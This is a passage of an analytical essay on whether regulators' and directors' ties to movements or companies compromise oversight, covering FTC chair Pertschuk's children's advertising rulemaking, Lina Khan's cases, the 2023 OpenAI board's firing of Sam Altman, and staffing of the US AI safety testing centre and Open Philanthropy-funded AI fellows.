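Gesell applied this test to Pertschuk because a 1975 law had given FTC rulemaking some features of a trial, such as limited cross-examination of witnesses. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, Gesell thought Pertschuk should have been as careful in public as someone judging a case.

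Two of the three appeals judges disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). They held that a court should remove an official from rulemaking only on a "clear and convincing" showing of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome, and that Pertschuk's statements didn't meet that test. Judge Edward Tamm, who had also written the *Cinderella* opinion, said the court had never meant the *Cinderella* test to apply to proceedings like this one.

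Tamm's main reason was that writing a rule resembles passing a law, and people don't expect members of Congress to be neutral about a bill. A judge in a case like *Cinderella* has to find out what one school did, whereas a rulemaker has to decide what a whole industry should do in future. The facts relevant to a rule are general, such as whether young children understand adverts, and they are mixed up with predictions and policy choices.

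Judge Harold Leventhal added that an agency can't sensibly begin a rulemaking unless someone there already thinks there is a problem. He called it "the height of absurdity" to put companies through the process otherwise. Presidents also appoint officials to carry out particular laws, and expect them to want those laws enforced. If courts removed every official with strong convictions, they would remove people for the quality that got them appointed, and elections would have much less effect on what agencies do.

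The dissenting judge, George MacKinnon, thought the new test was practically impossible to meet, and compared it to a fence that is "horse high, pig tight and bull strong". He would have removed any commissioner who was more likely than not to be unfair because of substantial bias about a critical fact. He also rejected the comparison with Congress, because voters can turn out a biased congressman and 534 other members dilute the bias of any one of them, while the FTC has only five commissioners, all unelected.

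MacKinnon also quoted Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, who found it hard to recall "so vigorous an expression of prejudgement" in a pending rulemaking. That description of Pertschuk's remarks seems fair, though Scalia thought Gesell should have based his ruling on Congress's intent in the 1975 law rather than on the Constitution.

The majority was probably right about rulemaking in general, but Pertschuk is an awkward example. His letter about the burden of proof reads as if he had already reached his conclusion and was choosing an argument for it. But an official who is convinced may still be able to change his mind, and hardly anyone writes a letter admitting that he can't. The test therefore protects nearly every official who says, as Pertschuk did at the end of his speech, that "we must be rigorous and open-minded".

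These tests don't bind a private AI evaluator, but the distinction behind them is useful. Someone helping to write general safety standards is in roughly Pertschuk's position, where a known conviction about AI risk is tolerable. Someone deciding whether one company's model is too dangerous to release is closer to Dixon's position, so any opinion they have already expressed publicly about that company matters much more.

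### Winning in court and losing in Congress

The victory did Pertschuk little good. Tracy Westen, who had been in charge of developing the rule, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that Pertschuk stepped aside anyway to make sure the proceeding looked fair. That left four commissioners to vote.

By then the FTC had much bigger problems. In March 1978, before the formal proposal, the *Washington Post* had called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". The industries opposed to the plan raised $16 million, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly shut down in the spring of 1980.

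On 28 May 1980 President Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act. It left the agency's basic enforcement powers unchanged, as Kintner, Smith and Goldston note in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*. But it barred the FTC from basing any rule in the children's advertising proceeding on the claim that the adverts were unfair. The FTC could still argue that they were deceptive, a narrower ground, but it closed the proceeding in 1981 without adopting a rule.

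The appeals court had ruled only that Pertschuk could take part. It couldn't make senators trust him or require Congress to fund his work. At the end of 1979 he had legal authority over the rule, but he had already lost most of the political support he needed to use it.

In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) put part of the blame on himself. He had assumed that few politicians would side with junk food advertisers against children, and had vowed that Congress would have "to break my arm" before he gave up the proceeding. His colleagues eventually decided that the best way to answer charges of bias was for him, as chairman, to keep quiet.

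Pertschuk had also neglected Congress. He waited nearly a year before calling on Joseph Early, a Massachusetts congressman on the subcommittee that set the FTC's budget. By then Early had heard about the agency from a friend who lobbied for the sugar, cereal and broadcasting industries. At a hearing in March 1979, Early asked what the FTC had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, and Pertschuk couldn't think of anything. Afterwards his staff ordered three days of the Worcester newspaper and found 15 adverts that showed benefits from the agency's work, such as discounts on Levi's jeans, and Pertschuk wrote to Early about them. At the next year's hearing, Early said that much of what the FTC did was valuable. By then Pertschuk still hadn't given up any of his ties to the consumer movement.

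This is weak evidence, because it concerns one congressman and comes from Pertschuk's own account of himself. Pertschuk also thought that no amount of charm would have stopped the wider revolt against regulation. But Early was complaining about what the agency did for his voters, so a better answer about the chairman's neutrality probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

### Had the consumer movement captured the FTC?

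Critics had a decent case that Pertschuk shared the movement's outlook. *The “kid vid” crusade* (Mnookin and Foote, 1980) compared him to "a true believer" leading his followers into battle. As chairman, he announced his legal theory at a petitioner's conference, which makes two of Kwak's three routes, identity and relationships, easy to see.

Carpenter and Moss would ask for more evidence. The FTC did move towards what the petitioners wanted, and they had tried to move it. Whether they caused the move is less clear, since the head of the Food and Drug Administration had also urged the FTC to act. The agency had also been keen to make rules before Pertschuk became chairman. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by William MacLeod, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, and his colleagues Brunins and Kertesz, lists 28 major rules from the period. By its count, the agency had first proposed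 24 of them before 1977, mostly under chairmen appointed by Republican presidents.

It is also hard to show that the proposal went against the public interest. The FTC collected more than 60,000 pages of comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts, so the industry had every chance to argue that it did. In 1981 the staff concluded that children six and under can't properly evaluate advertising, which supported the petitioners. But they couldn't show that the adverts were causing tooth decay, and they found no workable way to protect the youngest children.

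The ban was hard to target because young children watch television with everyone else. Westen says that only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience in which about half the viewers were six or seven. To cover Saturday morning television, the FTC would have had to ban adverts wherever young children made up about 19% of the audience, which meant banning them for the other 81% as well. Sugary food was also hard to define. Dried fruit was worse for teeth than many sweets, and potato crisps were among the worst foods.

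People still disagree about why the staff gave up. Pertschuk was not surprised that they discovered these difficulties after Congress had punished the agency. MacLeod and colleagues accept that political pressure led the staff to look again, but point out that the 1981 report was based on a painstaking review of the evidence. Westen, who wanted the rule, says the reasons were mainly political but the practical problems were real. If he is right, the original proposal was badly designed, and a more sceptical chairman might have noticed sooner.

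That is a cost of a shared outlook, but it falls well short of capture. The evidence shows one overconfident proposal, whereas Carpenter and Moss require policy to be distorted repeatedly. The movement also got its candidate into the job openly, since an elected president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. If this were capture, almost any appointment that pleases a party's supporters would be too.

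By the same standard, a claim that effective altruists have captured an AI safety body would need evidence about the body's decisions, not just its staff's backgrounds.

### Lina Khan and the companies she had written about

Lina Khan, who became FTC chair in June 2021, had written about particular companies, whereas Pertschuk had attacked a whole industry's advertising. *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she published as a law student, argued that antitrust law had failed to deal with Amazon's power. She had also worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and for a House subcommittee that investigated Amazon, Facebook and other technology companies. Within a month of her appointment, Amazon and Facebook each asked for her removal from their cases, arguing that she had already made up her mind about them.

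Neither company succeeded. In August 2021 Khan voted to file a revised antitrust complaint against Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta. The company asked Judge James Boasberg to dismiss the case, partly because of her vote. He refused in January 2022, reasoning that a commissioner who votes to sue is acting like a prosecutor, who may believe that the defendant broke the law. Boasberg would decide whether the company had, and in November 2025, after a trial, he ruled for Meta. Khan also voted for the FTC's September 2023 lawsuit against Amazon.

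Khan came closest to the *Cinderella* problem in 2022, when the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software. Part of the case was before the agency's own tribunal, where the commissioners have the final say, so Khan could have ended up judging it. An FTC ethics official advised her to step aside for the sake of appearances, though no rule required it. She stayed on. Christine Wilson, the only Republican commissioner at the time, cited Khan's participation as one of her reasons for resigning in February 2023. The FTC failed to get an injunction and dropped the case that month, so no appeals court ruled on whether Khan should have taken part.

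Khan's legal position in the Facebook case was sound because someone else would give the verdict. This arrangement is useful for an overseer with strong views. Meta won the case, so it had little reason to complain of a biased judge.

Boasberg's ruling didn't settle the political argument, however. Wilson's resignation gave Khan's critics a due process complaint they could make without discussing whether Meta was a monopoly, much as Gesell's ruling had given Pertschuk's critics one. Khan kept her job and her cases, but some people lost confidence that the agency would treat these companies fairly, and Boasberg hadn't ruled on that.

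### Are the ties just an excuse?

Supporters of both chairs replied that the companies attacked the regulator's background because they disliked the regulation. There is plenty of evidence for this. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how Congress cut back the FTC's authority over funerals, insurance, product standards and trademarks as well as children's advertising. Pertschuk's speeches about cartoons can't explain the insurers' opposition. *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?* (Nader, 1999) called the 1980 law "corporate power incarnate".

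The Facebook case supports the same conclusion. The FTC first sued the company in December 2020, before Khan arrived, under a chairman whom President Trump had appointed. It took the case to trial in 2025, after she had left. Facebook fought it throughout. Taking Khan off the case would have removed one of the company's arguments, but the company would still have had a reason to fight.

The timing of the complaint against Pertschuk also looks suspicious, but it proves very little. Although the advertisers had known about his speech for months and objected only after the FTC proposed its rule, there was no proceeding for him to withdraw from until then.

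A company's complaint can also be true even if its motive is selfish. Dixon had mocked the charm school's adverts, and the school's wish to escape punishment didn't make his participation any fairer. Some of Pertschuk's critics had no commercial motive. Gesell was a judge, and the *Post* was normally friendly to an active FTC. One advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk with delight that the *Post*'s editorial had come "not from our guys but from their guy". Beales, who ran consumer protection at the FTC when he wrote about the affair in 2004, thinks Congress was reacting to a gross overreach as well as to skilful lobbying.

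The funeral rule helps to separate the effect of the chairman's ties from the effect of the regulation. While the FTC was fighting over cereal adverts, it was also trying to make funeral directors give customers an itemised price list. The same chairman, with the same friends, led both efforts. The House voted two to one to kill the funeral rule in 1979, but it survived the final deal and the FTC issued it in 1982. Pertschuk thought it did better because anyone could understand it, elderly people wrote to Congress in its defence, the press was solidly in favour, and other businesses left the funeral directors to fight alone.

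Pertschuk's ties to the consumer movement probably did serious damage only where the proposal was already vulnerable. If most people had been objecting to the movement's influence, both rules should have failed. For the children's rule, his ties gave the industry grounds to sue. Gesell's order stood for more than a year, and Leventhal called it "a stain" on the proceeding.

The attacks also brought the FTC and the movement closer together. Consumer groups had previously spent much of their energy criticising the agency for doing too little. When Congress threatened the agency, they joined labour unions and groups for the elderly in a coalition to save it. An FTC official who had once lobbied for the Consumer Federation of America kept the members informed, and Pertschuk later described the agency as "a full, if silent partner" in planning their strategy. One senator became convinced that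 Pertschuk controlled everything Nader said. Pertschuk said this was wrong, but by 1980 the agency and the movement were allies.

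## What happened to people with movement ties who were given power over AI?

OpenAI's directors had firmer legal authority over their chief executive, Sam Altman, than Pertschuk had over cereal adverts, but they lost their fight much faster. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss Altman whenever it thought fit. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023 and had agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had removed him soon lost their seats.

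Two of those four had strong ties to effective altruism, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement for what had happened.

### Two directors out of six

The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four acted against Altman. Helen Toner worked on strategy at a Georgetown University research centre and had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND, sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both women were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI doomerism caused OpenAI's Sam Altman firing fiasco*. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist.

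Days before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman had told a reporter that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Perhaps he meant that none of them used the label, but McCauley's seat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism was about as close as one can get to declared membership. His denial allowed reporters to present her position as a discovery, much as McIntyre had presented Teske's scenario.

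On the movement's forum, a commenter under *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* also counted two affiliated directors among the four. Some journalists counted more. The news site Semafor said that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to effective altruism, and Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* objected that Semafor's only evidence was about his past work. The count matters because removing Altman took a majority of the six directors, so Toner and McCauley needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

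OpenAI's leaders were already worried about how the board looked. Bankman-Fried had just been convicted, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives feared the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before the firing, they discussed this in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read. One of them argued that OpenAI should "uplevel" its independence by weakening its ties to the movement.

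Some of these fears focused on Toner. In October she had published a paper that praised Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, for delaying the release of its chatbot. Altman told her that she had harmed the company, and he tried to get her off the board. Her ties were therefore already reducing her support, but they weren't the only cause, because most chief executives would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor.

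### The charge of religion

Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, made the best-known case against the directors in an opinion piece for The Information. He wrote that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed the enormous benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. Fortune (2023) collected other hostile reactions, including a complaint from the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase about an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". ("Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

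Khosla had money at stake, but his argument still deserves an answer. He thought the directors' impressive academic titles had given them a false sense that they understood how start-ups work. He also thought they had given too much weight to speculative dangers and too little to patients and schoolchildren who could use the technology soon. The first complaint is about competence and the second is about values, so both could apply even to an honest director.

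One of Toner's remarks seemed to support the complaint about values. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, she replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. She had a point about the mission, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and a company can fail at that while staying in business. But she was speaking to people who had built the company, and her reply was very likely to convince them that she didn't share their values.

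Khosla's argument still depends on a factual claim, that the directors fired Altman because of what they believed about the dangers of AI.

### Why the directors said they did it

In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors hadn't been trying to slow OpenAI down. Toner also told the *Journal* that the problem was trust, not AI safety, according to Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*.

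The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the previous board had removed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm thought the board's announcement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require it to remove him.

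OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI never released the full report. The company had an obvious interest in telling customers that nobody had found its products unsafe. However, the conclusion also undermined a story that suited Altman's side, that effective altruists had staged a coup. The conclusion that safety fears didn't drive the firing is probably true, since Toner and the company that replaced her agree on it.

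Safety did come up, though. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI responded by citing the review. Both accounts can be true, because a director can be angry about being misled without thinking the product is dangerous.

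This suggests a better version of Khosla's charge. Worrying about catastrophe may affect directors' judgment by making them more attentive to safety processes than other directors would be, and less forgiving when someone misdescribes those processes. But checking the chief executive's statements about safety was part of these directors' job, and a board that didn't care whether those statements were accurate would have been a poor overseer.

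### What came out later

Much of the evidence against the coup story became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He wrote it at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, and thought Altman should be fired. He had considered this for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

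Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Toner also said at the trial that Sutskever had started the conversation, and she described a "pattern of behavior" rather than one decisive act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

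The case against Altman came largely from two senior insiders, and nobody has shown that either is an effective altruist. Their evidence could still be wrong. Sutskever admitted relying on Murati for several stories without checking them with the people involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

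The deposition also gave the directors' critics new material. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky had helped to lead, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever then testified that, on the weekend after the firing, the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run it. He recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

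Toner says this is false. Marketing AI Institute reports that she denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors favoured a merger. She and Sutskever agree that the call took place, and he says the talks ended very quickly. The talks began after the firing, so they are weak evidence of why the board acted. But a director with social ties to a rival's founders should expect suspicion if she even discusses handing them the company, and that suspicion is more about a conflict of interest than anyone's philosophy.

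### Did the ties sink the board?

Toner and McCauley would very probably have lost to Altman even if they had had no ties to effective altruism. The board fired a popular chief executive without giving examples of what he had done. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance or giving Altman a chance to respond. Microsoft, which had invested billions, quickly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

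The directors kept their discussions secret because Sutskever feared that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". But this meant they couldn't spend a month winning over investors and staff first. Afterwards they still gave no examples, apparently because they felt bound by confidentiality. Murati's screenshots might have swayed some employees that weekend, but the public didn't learn where they had come from until years later.

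The directors also misjudged their support inside the company. Senior leaders had complained to them about Altman, so the directors had some reason to expect the executives to back them. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

Some employees signed the staff letter for reasons other than defending Altman or rejecting the movement. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Some employees must have disliked effective altruism, but the signatures don't show how many.

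The best evidence that the ties mattered is that Toner and McCauley lost their seats while D'Angelo, who had also voted for the firing, kept his. But Sutskever lost his seat too, although he had no formal tie to the movement and had by then changed sides. When questioning Altman in court, Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman's conditions for returning had included firing the original board, which would have removed D'Angelo as well. Four people are too few to establish whether the ties mattered.

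The ties more plausibly did damage through inexperience. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Semafor's journalists blamed this on the movement, whose followers they thought were more effective on message boards than in boardrooms. A young movement that fills powerful positions from its own circle will tend to choose people who have never run a contested dismissal. But Sutskever, who wrote the memo, was no more experienced.

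The directors' ties and the board's silence each made the other more damaging. The board gave only one vague sentence of explanation and no evidence. As with Wood's environmental lawyer, the audience had another explanation available, because anybody could look up the directors' ties. Altman's advisers promoted that explanation. Chris Lehane, who handled crisis communications for him that weekend, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi, who shares the directors' worries about AI, calls this a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies.

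The coup explanation has lasted anyway. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one commenter complained that the coup had become many people's "cached explanation", the one they remember without thinking it through. The ties probably had little effect on whether the board won that week, but a much larger one on what people later believed about it.

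### A safety researcher joins the government

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign because Paul Christiano was about to get a senior job at the US AI Safety Institute, which the agency houses. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and had founded the Alignment Research Center. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that his hiring had been rushed through without anyone knowing about it until that day.

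VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't give the number of people threatening to resign or make clear whether the sources worked at NIST. Civil servants who criticise an appointment have good reason to stay anonymous, so the report may well be accurate, but readers can't tell from it how widespread the objection was.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano. A presidential order had required the institute to examine whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He added that the institute had to hire quickly to meet the order's deadlines. But he sympathised with the staff. NIST is known for careful measurement, and it had little experience measuring dangers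 that were still hypothetical.

The staff's worry was reasonable in one respect, because when nobody has agreed how to measure a danger, the prior beliefs of whoever designs the first tests can easily influence them. But Christiano hadn't tested anything for the government yet, so his critics had no government work of his to object to. His belief that AI could be catastrophic was also closely connected to his expertise, since most people who had spent years on the problem thought it was serious.

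In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Christiano to the institute's leadership team, alongside people with quite different backgrounds, including the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich (SiliconANGLE, 2024). No wave of resignations became public. Christiano stayed on as a senior technical adviser after President Trump took office and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration kept him even though its officials used "effective altruism" as an insult and he was one of the best-known researchers with ties to the movement.

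### From the government to OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Christiano to the board of the foundation that controls it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he would also join the foundation's safety and security committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says that committee has the final say over the release of new models. Christiano had warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

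OpenAI's executives had wanted more distance from people like him three years earlier, but the OpenAI Foundation now praised him as "an independent voice" and said its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have wanted a respected critic's name on its board during an alarming year. Either way, it evidently no longer thought such a tie would do it more harm than good.

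Under the terms of his appointment, Christiano could not stop a release without persuading others. He is one member of a committee that Zico Kolter chairs and a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, held two of the four votes that removed Altman.

Critics worried in 2024 that Christiano would exaggerate the danger of AI, but the complaint in 2026 was that he was too close to the industry. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. This objection is more conventional, and it is stronger in his case because he planned to keep his government post while serving on the board of a company whose models the government tests.

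To deal with this, he will recuse himself from all government work involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The wider recusal makes sense because an unfavourable report on a rival could help OpenAI, but it takes one of the government's most experienced evaluators off its evaluations. Even after recusing himself, he will still know whatever he learned about rivals' models while testing them.

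### Fired for working at Anthropic?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the testing centre, but he was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the department asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The reported objection was therefore to his former employer rather than to effective altruism. A department official was less specific, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go another way, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

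The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Earlier that year the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced that no organisation doing business with the US military could do business with the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that Anthropic was challenging the sanctions in court and that no other AI company had faced equivalent ones.

A past job at Anthropic is a tie to a company, and it can create an ordinary conflict of interest if the person still owns shares, hopes to return or feels loyal to old colleagues. That person might judge Anthropic's models too leniently, whatever they think about the far future. An effective altruist who has never worked for an AI company has none of these interests, though they may be inclined to see danger in every company's models. Burns could have resolved most of such a conflict by selling any shares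 and staying out of decisions about Anthropic.

Critics often treat ties to Anthropic and ties to effective altruism as the same thing because so many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had links to the movement. White House officials may have assumed that Burns, as a former Anthropic researcher, must be an effective altruist. But Christiano's ties to the movement were much better known than any Burns had, and he kept his job at the same centre. This suggests that the tie to Anthropic was what mattered, although Christiano was an adviser, and the White House may have cared less about an adviser than about a director, who is far more visible.

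Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports don't mention that as a reason for removing him. If the worry had been that a tester might favour a former employer, his time at OpenAI should have counted against him too. The reported objection looks more like hostility to one company than a general rule about independence.

### The centre without them

The next director, Chris Fall, had no such history. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after about three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, notes that nobody gave a reason. The head of NIST took over as acting director.

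By then the centre's independence was in doubt for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd is a Republican, like the president, which makes his letter harder to dismiss as partisan. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre months earlier.

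In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, to report to it informally. The article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. VentureBeat had at least as many sources for the threatened resignations, but the October report had already described a similar arrangement and cited a White House official. Outsiders could also see that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

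Some people quoted in the article feared that the White House would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. An elected president is also entitled to direct a government agency, and testers who answer to nobody would also raise problems.

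But a tester that answers to politicians who want fast development is also biased. Anyone who suspects the White House of pressuring the centre should discount its favourable findings, just as they would discount those of an evaluator too close to a company. When the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no findings to assess. Removing a director because of a former employer solved neither problem.

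### Did investors face the same objections?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping his role at his investment firm. He sold some of his holdings, and the White House gave him ethics waivers for others. Democrats in Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of a conflict of interest, and the press examined his remaining technology investments. Sacks denied wrongdoing, and the White House supported him.

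Officials with investor ties also met objections, but mostly different ones. Critics objected more to Sacks's financial interests than to his belief that AI companies need light regulation, while they objected to Toner, McCauley and Christiano for their beliefs, which some called a religion or a cult. Yet the view that fast development will do enormous good is as much a prior conviction as the view that it could be catastrophic, and an official could hold either too firmly to notice contrary evidence.

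The White House waived Sacks's current financial interests but reportedly treated a past job as disqualifying for Burns. Kratsios helped to manage the centre that tests AI developers' models, although he had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to those developers.

Defenders of the administration can fairly point out that the two jobs were different. Sacks advised on policy, and presidents are supposed to choose advisers who agree with them, as Judge Leventhal argued in Pertschuk's case. Burns would have run a testing centre that judges particular companies' products, where an earlier tie to one of those companies matters more. This difference would justify strict rules for the centre, but the same rules would apply to former employees of every company whose products its work affects, and to the White House officials who now help to run it.

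## Does the movement's money compromise AI oversight?

Sacks's critics objected to his investments. Effective altruism's critics also have an argument about money, which is that a grant can influence even people who reject the movement's philosophy. The argument reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

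### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico found that it was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Their salaries came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies.

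The law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries, and other science organisations do so. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent years trying to steer Washington towards rules on catastrophic AI risk, so by his standard a Horizon fellow shouldn't draft an AI bill.

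Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that candidates didn't have to share any particular worldview. Horizon could therefore have attracted mostly people with its funder's concerns without testing applicants' beliefs.

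Politico knew of nearly $3 million that Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows, and a spokesman wouldn't say how much it had spent since. It seems to have spent much more. GrantExec's database entry *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $11.84 million from the couple's foundation for Horizon in a single year, along with $17.89 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and $10.5 million for RAND. Together these come to about 13% of what the foundation gave that year. GrantExec labels the year 2024, but the assets it lists for the foundation match the tax return for the year to June 2023.

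Politico was right about who got the money, but its effect is much harder to show. In January 2024 Heinrich, Rounds and Young asked for $10 million to set up the US AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). The fourth senator who signed, Maria Cantwell, chaired a committee that had also had a Horizon fellow. Senators who are already working on AI are the ones most likely to want a free AI expert, so this overlap, though suspicious, doesn't by itself show that the money influenced the request.

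Within days of Politico's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, made a better complaint. He thought that routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask its source.

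### A warning about RAND

In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST, which was setting up the safety institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, also from Politico, reports that they were alarmed by a plan NIST staff had described to the committee's staff on 2 November, to fund AI safety research at two outside groups without any apparent competition. They were also alarmed that NIST then didn't mention the plan at a public session on the institute or at a briefing for congressional staff. RAND, the think tank in the headline, didn't answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

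The committee had a good case, because an agency that gives away public money should let others compete for it, whoever the recipient's donors are. In its letter, the committee also complained that AI safety researchers relied too much on one another's work and too little on outside criticism. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as research that hadn't been through academic peer review.

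But the letter wasn't an attack on the institute itself. Two months later, three of its signers, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million to establish the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

The Science Committee was also one of the places where Politico had found a Horizon fellow. If the fellowships had given Open Philanthropy control of the committee, the committee's leaders would hardly have objected to public money for one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees. Their letter can't rule out subtler influence, but it is evidence against outright control.

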